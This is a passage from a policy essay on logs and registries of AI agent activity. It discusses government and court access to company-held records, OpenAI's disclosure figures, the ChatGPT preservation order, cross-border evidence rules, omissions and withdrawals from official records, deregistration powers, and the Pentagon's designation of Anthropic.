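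To find the few dangerous requests, software has to examine many harmless ones, so the company reads everything even though the government receives little. American courts have upheld a law that requires online services to report child abuse images they find, partly because it doesn't require them to look. A law that required deployers to scan every conversation couldn't be defended on that ground, but if the law required only reports, some companies might choose not to look.

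A narrow log could also become broad. Belgium's 2022 law limits the retention of communications data to certain areas, but Berthélémy and Lund say the government's criteria cover almost the whole country. A reasonable-sounding definition of risk could broaden a log of agent activity in the same way. An agent that orders the wrong dose of a medicine could kill someone, so a legislature might well classify every prescription drug purchase as high-risk. The log would then include Ruth's sertraline, along with the prescriptions of everyone else who lets an agent collect them.

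## Does leaving the log with companies keep the government out?

If Ruth's deployer keeps her log, officials can't browse it, but they can get her entries with a subpoena or a warrant. They have to ask for particular records each time, and someone outside their agency has to hand the records over. This protects a suspect much less than it protects people nobody is investigating. Part of the protection depends on the company's freedom to delete records, which a logging law would take away.

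### How a request works

American investigators can often issue a subpoena, a formal demand for records, without a judge's approval. To get a search warrant, they must first convince a judge that there is probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. OpenAI's policy on government requests, which took effect on 1 January, requires American authorities to have a warrant or its equivalent to get content, but only a subpoena or court order to get other information about a user (OpenAI, 2026). The request must identify the account and the period it covers.

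| | A company holds the log (OpenAI's policy) | The state holds a readable log, with no added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Who must justify the request? | The investigator, to a judge for content, but often to no judge for other data | An official, under the agency's own rules |
| Who can object first? | The company, and Ruth if she knows | Nobody outside the agency |
| Does Ruth find out? | Usually before disclosure, unless a gag order or an emergency prevents it | Only if a law requires notice |
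| What record remains? | Legal papers, which a court may seal, and a number in the company's published totals | The agency's own record of the search, if it keeps one |

A legislature could add most of the safeguards in the middle column to a state-run log, such as a judge's approval for each search and notice to Ruth afterwards. The second organisation is harder to replace, because an official who skips the warrant needs the company's help to search its log but could search a state-run log with only a password.

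Police may not need a warrant for all of Ruth's log. The Stored Communications Act, the main American law on data held by online services, protects content more than other records. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026) that a user's prompts and the model's responses are content, because courts have long treated text typed into search engines and website forms as content. If so, police would need a warrant for Ruth's instruction to her agent.

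It is less clear how the law would treat an entry that shows only that her agent paid a psychiatrist $40. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, notes that the details an agent passes to a tool may be content under one provision and system data under another. Police could argue that the entry is just a transaction record and subpoena it. The Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie* would help the deployer resist, but that case was about location records.

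### The first warrants for prompts

In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes the case. An undercover Homeland Security Investigations agent had been chatting with the administrator of several websites that hosted child abuse material, and the administrator described some of his ChatGPT prompts and the answers. The government didn't know who he was, so it gave OpenAI two of the prompts with their responses and asked for his name, address, payment data and other conversations. OpenAI apparently sent a spreadsheet.

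Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited, since text that specific could hardly match more than one account. But if OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can presumably also list every account that entered a more common prompt. A government could therefore ask a company for everyone whose agent paid the tenants' union, much as it could search its own log. OpenAI would have grounds to refuse, because its policy requires a request to identify the account unambiguously, but a court might not consider itself bound by that policy.

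The FBI has also used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Pfefferkorn notes that xAI's policy is vaguer than OpenAI's and that it mentions a subpoena as one possible form of legal process. How well a company-held log protects Ruth may depend on which company she chose.

Requests to OpenAI have grown quickly. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from OpenAI's half-yearly reports, and those for 2026 from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page:

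| Requests received | July–Dec 2024 | July–Dec 2025 | Jan–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |
| Total | 71 | 309 | 794 |

That is an elevenfold increase in 18 months, but it still involves a tiny share of users. In the second half of 2025, when about 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI disclosed data from at most 392 accounts, or about one in two million. A central log of the same activity would have held everyone's records.

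These totals exclude American national security demands, which the law lets OpenAI report only in broad ranges. For that half-year it reported 0 to 249 demands, affecting 0 to 249 accounts. Even the top of the range wouldn't change the comparison much.

Anthropic received no government requests in the first half of 2025, not counting any national security demands. In the second half, it received two requests for content, 20 for other data and seven to preserve data while the authorities obtained legal process. It provided data in response to both content requests but only seven of the other 20.

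OpenAI disclosed nothing in response to 100 of the 309 requests it received in late 2025. It may have rejected some and had no matching records for others. Officials can make emergency requests without going to court, which leaves the company as the only check. OpenAI disclosed data in response to one out of ten emergency requests.

These totals may not stay small. Pfefferkorn points out that after Google began complying with geofence warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. An agent's log would probably attract more requests than a chatbot's, since it shows what people did as well as what they asked about.

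### The order to keep deleted chats

Ruth's deployer might promise to delete her records after 30 days. OpenAI made a similar promise about chats that users deleted, but for more than four months a court order prevented it from keeping that promise.

The New York Times and other news organisations were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*) and wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence. In January, magistrate judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. On 13 May, after OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would save them voluntarily, Wang (2025) ordered it to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

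The users had very little say. Gizmodo reports that two of them asked Wang to overturn the order and that she refused. She rejected one request, from a business owner who feared for his company's trade secrets, because the company hadn't hired a lawyer to write it. In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

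OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap (2025), wrote in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that the exceptions to the order included the versions of ChatGPT for large companies and universities, and business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement. OpenAI had never stored those business customers' prompts or answers, so it had none to preserve.

The parties also disagreed about which logs OpenAI had to hand over. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the news organisations and other plaintiffs asked for 120 million logs and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and Stein agreed in January 2026. They relied on three safeguards: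 the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting how the plaintiffs could use the logs. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets, of 78 million and 10 million logs, again with identifying details removed, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026).

Warrants and similar demands had given governments the content of 84 OpenAI accounts in half a year, while a single lawsuit between private companies reached more than 100 million conversations. The plaintiffs weren't trying to identify anyone, and removing names makes the disclosure much less intrusive. But that would protect people less in an agent's log. Without Ruth's name, a month of entries would still include her psychiatrist, her landlord and Daniel Reyes, and anyone who knew of her connection to two of them could probably recognise her.

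Stein also reasoned that ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Chatrie* six months later, but that decision limits police searches. It doesn't directly limit what one company can demand from another in a lawsuit.

Private litigants can also ask for a particular person's records. If Ruth sued her employer, the employer's lawyers could subpoena her deployer. OpenAI tells users about such requests where the law allows, and may object if the lawyers haven't first tried to get the data from the user.

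### Orders from more than one country

A company that operates in several countries may have to obey all of their governments. For example, the American CLOUD Act of 2018 makes providers under American jurisdiction produce data they control, even if they store it abroad. It also allows agreements under which another country's police can send orders directly to American companies. Britain and Australia have such agreements.

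The EU's e-Evidence Regulation lets an authority in one country send an order for data directly to a provider in another. It has applied since 18 August 2026 everywhere in the EU except Denmark. The provider has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency, according to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*. An authority can also order it to preserve data for 60 days, with a possible extension of 30. The Regulation covers some services that store or process data for their users, according to CADE Project's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules*, so it probably covers many companies that run agents.

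These orders remove a step that used to protect users. OpenAI's January policy told authorities outside Ireland to go through the Irish legal system to get European users' data. ComplexDiscovery's *Seven days out* describes how a prosecutor can now demand a subscriber's details directly from the provider, without prior review by any authority in the provider's country. Penalties can be large. Clifford Chance's *EU e-Evidence Regulation and Directive* (2026) predicts that use of the new powers will vary across Europe. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) notes that many countries, including the Netherlands, had significant gaps in their implementation when the rules began to apply.

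Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law imposes a much more general duty, requiring organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep its secrets. Lawyers disagree about how much data this obliges companies to hand over. If Ruth used a Chinese company's agent, though, the company probably couldn't tell her about a request.

Two of these duties can easily conflict. Suppose Ruth moves to Dublin and her deployer's Irish subsidiary takes over her account. An American court then orders the parent company to produce her log under the CLOUD Act. But under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, a foreign court's order for personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement (European Data Protection Board, *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR*, 2025). The deployer might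 break European law if it obeys and American law if it refuses. Article 48 leaves open the GDPR's other grounds for transferring data, so it isn't a complete ban. In the reverse case, the e-Evidence Regulation lets a provider object that a European order conflicts with another country's law. If the authority that issued the order insists on it, a court in that authority's country decides.

The order to preserve ChatGPT logs created a conflict like this. OpenAI had told Wang that privacy laws around the world gave users a right to deletion, and she ordered it to keep the logs anyway. When Lightcap addressed whether this violated the GDPR, he said only that OpenAI was complying because it had to follow the law. In practice, the American order prevailed over European users' deletion requests until the parties themselves settled the matter. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing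 Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended the duty to save new logs from 26 September and let OpenAI stop preserving most of the saved logs from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain. OpenAI still had to keep logs from accounts linked to dozens of listed web domains, wherever the users were.

Leaving the log with a multinational company makes it harder for Ruth's own government to access, but easier for several other governments. A state-held log would be better protected from foreign courts. An American prosecutor can threaten Ruth's deployer with a fine, but would have to ask the Irish government for a record that only that government held.

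### Putting the records in escrow

Gillian Hadfield, Dan Hendrycks and Leo Wu (2026) have made one of the most detailed proposals for keeping agents accountable without a government registry. Agents would register with a third party, which would link each one to a responsible person or company. Each agent would then show a pseudonymous identifier that works like a licence plate. The identifiers are "pairwise", which normally means that each counterparty sees a different one. Hillside Pharmacy and Ruth's psychiatrist could each confirm that her agent was registered to a responsible person or company, but they couldn't match their records by comparing identifiers.

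The registry could also hold a profile with the agent's model, its principal and what it may do. A neutral third party would keep the sensitive parts in escrow and disclose them only if the agent had caused harm, and only through "due process of law". The scheme would be optional. A shop could ignore identity, check only that an identifier exists, or ask for parts of the profile when more was at stake. Hadfield and colleagues say the scheme would need no new law or government body.

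Escrow would limit what businesses and curious employees could see, but it would do little to limit a court. The escrow agreement binds only the parties who sign it, so a judge could order the holder to produce the data before anyone had proved harm. The registry could also make a government's work easier, because it would record which of Ruth's identifiers belonged together. A single order could then reconnect records that would otherwise take separate requests to every shop she used.

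The log's legal protection would also depend on what kind of company holds it. The Stored Communications Act protects content held by companies that offer communications, storage or computing services to the public. An escrow company that served only a few AI developers might not be covered, and police might then try to get the log with a subpoena, when the deployer would have insisted on a warrant.

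Escrow would protect Ruth better if she kept the only key to her encrypted profile, because the escrow holder could then turn over only unreadable data. But the registry's main purpose is to trace agents whose owners refuse to cooperate, and nobody could use the profile for that. In either version, the deployer would still have its own log of what the agent did, and an investigator could go to the deployer instead.

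### Companies that record too little

The government can't find an event in a company's log if the company never recorded it. ICLE argues that legal uncertainty gives companies a reason to record less than they should. In what it calls the "Telemetry Paradox," the detailed records a company needs to secure an agent are also the most likely to raise privacy problems.

ICLE gives the example of a hospital whose agent processes insurance claims. The hospital needs records of the agent's reasoning and tool use to spot billing errors, or to find out whether hidden instructions in a document have hijacked it. But those records may contain health information that the law requires the hospital to minimise. The US Federal Trade Commission has acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using AI surveillance without reasonable safeguards, but it has also ordered the alcohol delivery company Drizly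 to delete data it no longer needed.

When a company can't tell which mistake is worse, ICLE expects it to log only what a specific law demands. The log might then omit the agent's reasoning and unusual uses of tools, which investigators often need most. ICLE wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to define which records are necessary for security, who may see them and how long companies should keep them.

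The argument is plausible, but ICLE supports it mostly with economic models and studies of other privacy rules, and doesn't measure how many agent logs are missing. OpenAI has also kept tens of billions of chat logs despite the uncertainty. The problem is probably worst among small companies, as ICLE suggests, because they can't afford the lawyers or bear the risk.

### When the company has to keep the log

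A legal duty to keep records would solve much of this problem, but it would also remove a strong protection against the government, which is that companies can't hand over data they don't hold. After years of complying with geofence warrants, Google changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them. Judges had been approving many such warrants, so this change probably protected more people than the warrant requirement did. OpenAI's zero-retention customers escaped the preservation order because OpenAI hadn't kept their data.

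A provider can't offer an agent without a log if the law requires one. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will bar providers of high-risk hiring and lending agents from offering a version without the required logs, and regulators will be able to request those logs without a court order. A preservation demand can also make a company keep records it would otherwise delete. If American authorities ask, OpenAI will hold a user's data for 90 days, and then another 90, while they obtain legal process.

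Under mandatory retention, an investigator still has to write a request, and the company can still object to a bad one. Whether those steps are enough depends mostly on what the law makes companies keep and what officials need in order to see it. Most people lose very little privacy if the law covers only lending agents, has companies keep the records for six months and requires a warrant for anything about an applicant. But if every deployer must keep every entry for five years and answer subpoenas within days, the government can reconstruct almost any month of Ruth's life. It would still have to ask her deployer, which might object or, unless a gag order forbids it, tell her.

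## What might a government leave out of the log, or use it to punish?

A government that runs the log can keep its own agents out of it, and it can use registration to shut out companies it dislikes. The record can become misleading if events are exempted by law, never submitted, refused by the operator, or later withdrawn by the government. An append-only log exposes only withdrawal, and only if someone outside the government has kept an earlier root hash.

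Suppose a city housing office uses an agent to assess applications, and the agent wrongly turns down Daniel Reyes, Ruth's friend from the tenants' union:

| What goes wrong | Example | Would the log's hashes reveal it? | Who else might notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law exempts the event | A police agent looks up Daniel's union payments, and the law keeps police agents out of the log | No | Anyone can read the exemption, but outsiders can't count the searches |
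| Nobody submits the event | The housing office doesn't send in the entry for Daniel's rejection | No | Daniel, who has the rejection letter |
| The operator refuses the entry | Daniel's own agent recorded the rejection, but the operator won't accept its entry | No | Daniel's deployer |
| The government withdraws the entry | The operator deletes the rejection after a newspaper asks about it | Yes, if someone outside kept an earlier root | Anyone who kept a copy |

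The proofs can't recover withdrawn entries. If the operator hides an entry's text but leaves its hash, the tree still verifies, and readers can tell only that an entry exists. If the government closes the whole log, nobody needs a proof to notice. Someone who had saved an entry with its proof and the signed root could show that it was once in the log, but any entries that nobody had copied would be lost.

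### Exemptions for state agents

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act doesn't require an intelligence agency to log or register what its AI agents do for those purposes. The exemption exists partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. A national parliament could still require logging.

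Police, migration and border agencies get the partial exemption. Their high-risk systems must still keep logs, but the systems are registered in the secure, non-public section of the EU database, as the European Commission's *Article 49* explains. The text of the article, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, limits these entries to certain fields, so the agencies can omit details such as the short description of the data a system uses and how it works. Only the Commission and certain national supervisors can read the entries, so an asylum seeker can't use the database to find out whether an AI system helped assess their claim.

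Governments have good reasons for some of this secrecy. If a public log showed that a police AI agent had requested a smuggler's travel records, the smuggler could destroy the evidence. A payment entry could identify an informant. A list of the signals that a border system checks would help people evade it.

But these reasons mostly justify restricting who can read an entry, often only for a time, rather than leaving it out. A judge can review a sealed entry years later, when the investigation is over, but only if the event was recorded. A log that covered citizens' agents but exempted police agents would also be one-sided, because it would contain Daniel's coach ticket but not the police search that found it.

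The civil liberties group Statewatch is much more critical. Its *EU's secretive "security AI" plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report* describes a "silicon curtain of secrecy" around police use of AI, and notes that police forces have claimed credit for many of the Act's exemptions. According to the report, meaningful supervision of police and migration systems will be extremely difficult. That may be too pessimistic, since supervisors can read the restricted section and the agencies have to keep logs. But the Act gives supervisors nothing to read about systems excluded on national security grounds, so the assessment would be fair for those.

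US federal agencies publish inventories of how they use AI. The 2020 executive order that established these inventories excluded AI in defence and national security systems, as well as AI embedded in common commercial products such as word processors. The second exclusion made sense when it mostly covered tools like spelling correction, but office software can now include agents that send email and edit files. Under that wording, an agency could use such an agent for official business without listing it.

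### Missing and refused entries

Even an agency that the law doesn't exempt may send no records. The National Law Enforcement Accountability Database, which the US Justice Department launched in December 2023, let agencies check whether a job applicant had a record of misconduct as a federal officer. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration Deactivates the National Law Enforcement Accountability Database* (2025) reports that 94 federal agencies took part. Of these, 54 submitted all the required records, and the other 40 reported that they had no qualifying incidents. Nobody could use the database to confirm those 40 reports, though many may have come from small agencies with clean records. State and local police could choose whether to contribute.

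Outsiders can sometimes estimate how much is missing. Since 2014, China's Supreme People's Court has required courts to upload most of their decisions to the public website China Judgments Online. Wu and Yang's *Missing Cases in China's Courts* describes how researchers used case numbers to measure the gaps. Each court division numbers its cases in order every year. If a division has published 30 judgments and the highest case number among them is 90, then 60 numbers are missing, an average of two before each published judgment. The best guess is that about two more cases lie above 90, so the division probably heard about 92 cases and published a third of them.

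The researchers checked their method against 110 known totals from work reports and internal statistics. The median error was 4.1 percent for criminal cases and 9.5 percent for civil and administrative ones. For 2013 to 2018, they estimated that courts published 68 percent of criminal cases, 57 percent of administrative cases and 40 percent of civil cases. Political embarrassment is probably not the main reason for the gaps, because administrative cases, which often involve citizens' disputes with government agencies, were published at a higher rate than civil cases. Wu and Yang think privacy explains part of the difference, especially in family disputes, and that political sensitivity may also contribute.

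The method fails if courts hide the numbers. Caixin's *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* (2026) reports that many Chinese courts had begun to black out case numbers and replace judges' names with "XXX". After a public backlash, the Supreme People's Court ordered them to stop in January. If a government had to number its own agents' actions consecutively and publish some of the entries, outsiders could similarly estimate how many it had withheld, including secret ones.

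A rejected entry is easier to detect than a silent omission because the company that submitted it knows it was rejected. The operator may have a good reason to reject an entry, since some will be forgeries, duplicates or in the wrong format. But it could also use a technicality to reject a true entry that is embarrassing. If the operator signs a receipt for an entry and then leaves it out of the log, the receipt proves the omission. If it refuses to issue a receipt, the dispute comes down to its word against the company's.

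The log would also have a gap if it accepted entries only from registered providers. Once the government removed a provider from the register, the log would stop recording that provider's agents, even though they might still be working on small shops' websites.

### Records that governments have withdrawn

China Judgments Online is the best-measured example of a government making an official record less public. The Supreme People's Court has given these figures for new judgments:

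| Period | Judgments published |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 19.2 million |
| 2021 | 14.9 million |
| 2022 | 10.4 million |
| 2023, to late December | 5.11 million |
| January–November 2024 | 8.1 million |

Online publication of judgments fell by 73 percent in three years and then partly recovered. The figures up to 2023 come from Pekingnology's *China's highest court defends restricting online publication of effective judgments* (2023), which translates the court's explanation, and the 2024 figure comes from the state-run Global Times' *Over 8.1 million new judgment documents published online in Jan-Nov in 2024* (2024). Wu and Yang count more than 166 million judgments on the site as of July 2026, up from 141 million in June 2023. That net gain of about 8 million a year is well below the peak.

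The court gave three reasons for the decline: the site was hard to search, it exposed private information, and companies were copying judgments in bulk to sell the data or, in some cases, extort people. The privacy reason is the strongest. The court described workers whom employers repeatedly rejected because of an old labour dispute, and businesses that struggled to get loans after a lawsuit became public. Poor search is a much weaker reason, since the obvious solution is to improve the search.

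The court was also building an internal database of all judgments, which it planned to use partly to look for signs of corruption by comparing lawyers' success rates before particular courts or judges. Journalists and academics could have done the same with a complete public record. A government that cut back a public log of agent activity could likewise keep the full version for itself. It could then monitor citizens as closely as before, but they would find it much harder to monitor officials.

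Courts also deleted judgments they had already published. Liebman, Stern and colleagues (2023) could study this in *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts* because they had their own dataset of all 42 million cases published between January 2014 and September 2018. More than 600,000 criminal judgments disappeared between 2020 and 2021, according to Wu and Yang. A saved root would have been enough to prove that someone had deleted entries, but the researchers needed copies to learn what the missing cases were about.

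Liebman and colleagues concluded that the deletions probably had several overlapping causes, many of them ad hoc. Officials seemed to worry about the courts' image at home and abroad, relations with other parts of the Party-State, evidence of social problems, and copycat crimes. A few sensitive cases could lead them to remove a whole category of mostly routine ones. Some of these motives are political in a broad sense, but the researchers inferred them largely from which cases had disappeared. Wu and Yang likewise describe the deletions as somewhat ad hoc rather than systematically political.

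The American misconduct database closed entirely. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the Biden executive order that had created it, and the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *National Law Enforcement Accountability Database* gives this as the reason for the closure. The database held 4,790 incidents involving 4,011 of about 148,000 federal officers. In the first eight months of 2024, agencies searched it 9,985 times and found 25 matches in which an applicant to one agency had a record at another. Its users were agencies rather than the public, so the closure mainly affected officials making hiring decisions.

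The political motive is clearer in this case. The New American's *DOJ Deletes Police Misconduct Database*, which cites a Washington Post report, says the White House dismissed the database as part of a "woke, anti-police" order. That shows that officials opposed the previous president's policy, but not that they wanted to hide a particular officer's record. Agencies presumably still have their own disciplinary files, but checking an applicant now takes more work.

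One president had created the database by executive order, so the next could end it the same way. A log that Congress established by statute would be harder to close. Some removals are fair, and the order required a procedure for officers to request the correction or removal of inaccurate records. In an append-only log, the operator could hide the text of a mistaken entry and add a correction.

### Deregistration as a punishment

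A government can also use a registry to stop an agent from operating. If the FTC deregistered Ruth's deployer under the U.S. Senate's June draft of the AI AGENT Act, her agent and those of all the deployer's other customers would lose their right to use large shopping sites. Ruth's agent could still order from Hillside Pharmacy's own website.

The FTC could deregister a provider if the provider or its agent breached the draft's duties. Some of these are fairly specific, such as a ban on selling users' data, but others are broad. An agent must act with the care of "an ordinarily prudent person" and must not act against its user's directions or reasonable expectations. If Ruth's agent ordered 100 mg tablets when she had asked for 50 mg, it would have breached the duty not to act against her directions.

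It's unclear whether a single violation would be enough to deregister a provider. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Warner's office mentions deregistration for providers with "repeat violations", but the deregistration clause in the draft bill sets no minimum number. Another clause attributes a "pattern or practice" of violations by an agent to its provider. A court might read the two clauses together and require a pattern, but a provider couldn't count on that.

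An official could also easily find a pattern of mistakes in the log, even if a provider's agents were very reliable. If they placed a million orders a day and got only one in 100,000 wrong, they would still make ten mistakes a day. If every large provider constantly breaks the rules, the regulator has to choose which ones to punish. Under the draft, the FTC would have to open an investigation to see a provider's records. With a central log, an official could pick a company first and then search its entries for an offence. The log could also help the company prove unfair treatment if its competitors had made more mistakes and kept their registrations, but only if the company or a judge could see the competitors' entries.

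The draft protects providers better against platforms than against the FTC. A platform that refuses an agent on security or privacy grounds must tell the provider why and give it time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider can then appeal to the FTC. The draft leaves the procedure for deregistration to rules that the FTC would write. A certificate from an independent body would create a presumption that the provider had complied, but the FTC could rebut that presumption. The FTC would also decide which bodies to recognise.

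General administrative law would fill some of the gap. The Administrative Procedure Act counts a registration as a licence, and an agency normally has to give the holder written notice and a chance to comply before revoking one. The exceptions are wilful violations and cases where public health, interest or safety requires faster action. If the FTC wanted to act quickly against a provider, it would probably argue that an exception applied.

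The FTC could also deregister individuals who run their own agents. If Daniel lost his registration, he could still use the large platforms by hand. Losing it would be an inconvenience now, but it could become a serious penalty if most people relied on agents for banking and job applications.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A federal court has found that the American government used its administrative powers to retaliate against an AI company, though the case didn't involve a log or registry of agents. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products,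 and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The department also designated the company a supply-chain risk, a category meant for suppliers that might spy on the government or sabotage its systems.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued the first final ruling on 27 August, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished the company for protected speech, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and violated the procurement statute. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that she permanently barred the government from enforcing the measures.

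Lin relied heavily on what officials had said and done at the time. Their whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions. In court, the government backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. A few days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security instead. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but not that it could impose such broad penalties for criticism.

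On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the second statute or the Constitution. Because the ruling also covered the Constitution, the different statutes don't fully explain the disagreement. In April, the court had declined to suspend the designation while the case continued, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a conflict.

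On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

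The government's supporters dispute that this was only about speech. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. This is a strong argument for buying from another company, but a weaker one for stopping contractors from dealing with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military.

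A log of agent activity could make retaliation harder to prove. Anthropic's case in California was strong partly because officials had attacked the company publicly and had little other evidence against it. A regulator with a log could say nothing in public and cite a list of genuine violations, with times and agent identifiers. The company would then have to show that officials had searched for those violations because of something it had said. It would also have to stay in business until a court ruled. Lin's final judgment came six months after the first measures against Anthropic, and a small provider of shopping agents might not last that long.

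### Courts, auditors and freedom of information

Supporters of a state-run log can point out that companies leave things out too, as METR found at OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies can often do this lawfully, whereas a government has to answer to courts and auditors and comply with freedom-of-information laws.

People can usually sue only over harm they know about. Anthropic knew the government had designated it, and could afford to sue in two courts at once. If an exempt police agent searched Daniel's entries, he would probably never find out. Judges may also defer to the government on national security, where exemptions are broadest.

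Auditors can look for problems that no victim has noticed, but they often can't order a remedy. After the misconduct database closed, the watchdog group CREW's *Shutting down the National Law Enforcement Accountability Database* argued that the Justice Department appeared to have broken a law requiring agencies to notify the National Archives when they remove or delete records. CREW asked the department's inspector general and the acting national archivist to investigate. The department says it is decommissioning the database according to federal standards. An inspector general can investigate and publish a critical report but can't make the department reopen a database.

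Freedom-of-information laws are even less useful for finding omissions. The American law gives people a right to request existing records but doesn't require an agency to create new ones, so Daniel couldn't use it to get an entry the housing office never made. It also exempts classified information and many law enforcement records, which cover much of what a government would be most likely to keep out of the log. China's Supreme People's Court similarly argued that the law gives the public access to judgments but doesn't require courts to put them all on one website. People can ask a court for a judgment they have heard of, but without a complete public list they may not know the others exist.

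## What happens when each country requires its own log?

A government that distrusts foreign companies' records probably won't trust a foreign government's log either, so several countries may, with good reason, each require their own. But even logs kept honestly would conflict on many cross-border transactions, and a court might have no technical way to tell which log was right. Financial regulators have had this problem with derivatives since 2009. At the end of 2025, about a tenth of the EU's derivatives records still had no corresponding report from the other party.

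### Why a country would want its own

Suppose an agent defrauds hundreds of people in Toronto, and the only full record of what it did is in a log that the American government runs. Canadian police could read the log only while American law allowed it and American officials cooperated. Either could change after an election or a trade dispute, perhaps in the middle of the investigation.

Canada has already had a mild version of this problem. In 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed that companies should report privately negotiated derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil) to trade repositories, which are central databases for regulators. All the repositories that Canada relied on were in the United States. For trades that weren't reportable in Canada, American law required an authority that wanted the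 records to first promise to cover certain costs if someone sued over the data, according to *Trade reporting legal barriers* (2018) from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators.

Many authorities couldn't accept this condition. The FSB's *Thematic Review on OTC Derivatives Trade Reporting* (2015) found that no foreign authority had access to the data companies reported to American repositories under American rules. Congress repealed the condition in December 2015, and the American derivatives regulator removed it from its own rules in June 2018.

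The EU also required an international agreement before regulators from a country with its own repository could search the EU's directly. Some American regulators thought such an agreement would count as a treaty under US law. According to the FSB, no country had sought access on those terms by 2018. The governments involved were mostly friendly and had publicly promised to cooperate, and a government would have even less reason to rely on a rival.

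Keeping a log at home would also make evidence about a country's citizens harder for foreign courts to obtain. A multinational company may have to obey courts in several countries even when their orders conflict. This is a reason for Canada to have a copy its own courts can reach, but not a reason to let Canadian officials browse everyone's entries. A Canadian log also wouldn't remove Canadians' data from the American one.

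### One purchase in four logs

Jonas Vogt, who lives in Leipzig, asks his agent to buy a handmade rug for no more than €500. A German deployer runs the agent on an American cloud company's servers. The agent finds a rug at a shop in Jaipur and pays through a firm in Singapore that converts euros into rupees.

Suppose each of the four countries requires the companies on its territory to report what agents do to a national log. None of them appears to do this yet, and the entries below are invented:

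| | German log | American log | Singaporean log | Indian log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Deployer | Cloud company | Payment firm | Shop |
| Identifier | agent-7730 | Session 5F2C | Payment 88104 | Order 1046 |
| Local time | 1 Dec, 23:58 | 1 Dec, 17:58 | 2 Dec, 07:03 | 2 Dec, 04:41 |
| Principal | Jonas Vogt | The deployer | The deployer | J. Vogt |
| Action | Ordered a rug | Ran an agent | Converted and sent money | Accepted an order |
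| Amount | €480 | $0.02 | €480 in, 49,300 rupees out | 49,300 rupees |

Every entry is true, but the four logs share no identifier. An investigator would have to match the entries by time and amount, which would be difficult if the shop had sold several rugs that night.

Time zones are easy to convert, but the payment is still five minutes later than the order, and the shop's acceptance is 13 minutes later, because the companies recorded different moments. Inaccurate clocks are a bigger problem when events are close together. If an agent places an order and cancels it a second later, logs whose clocks differ by two seconds could show the cancellation first.

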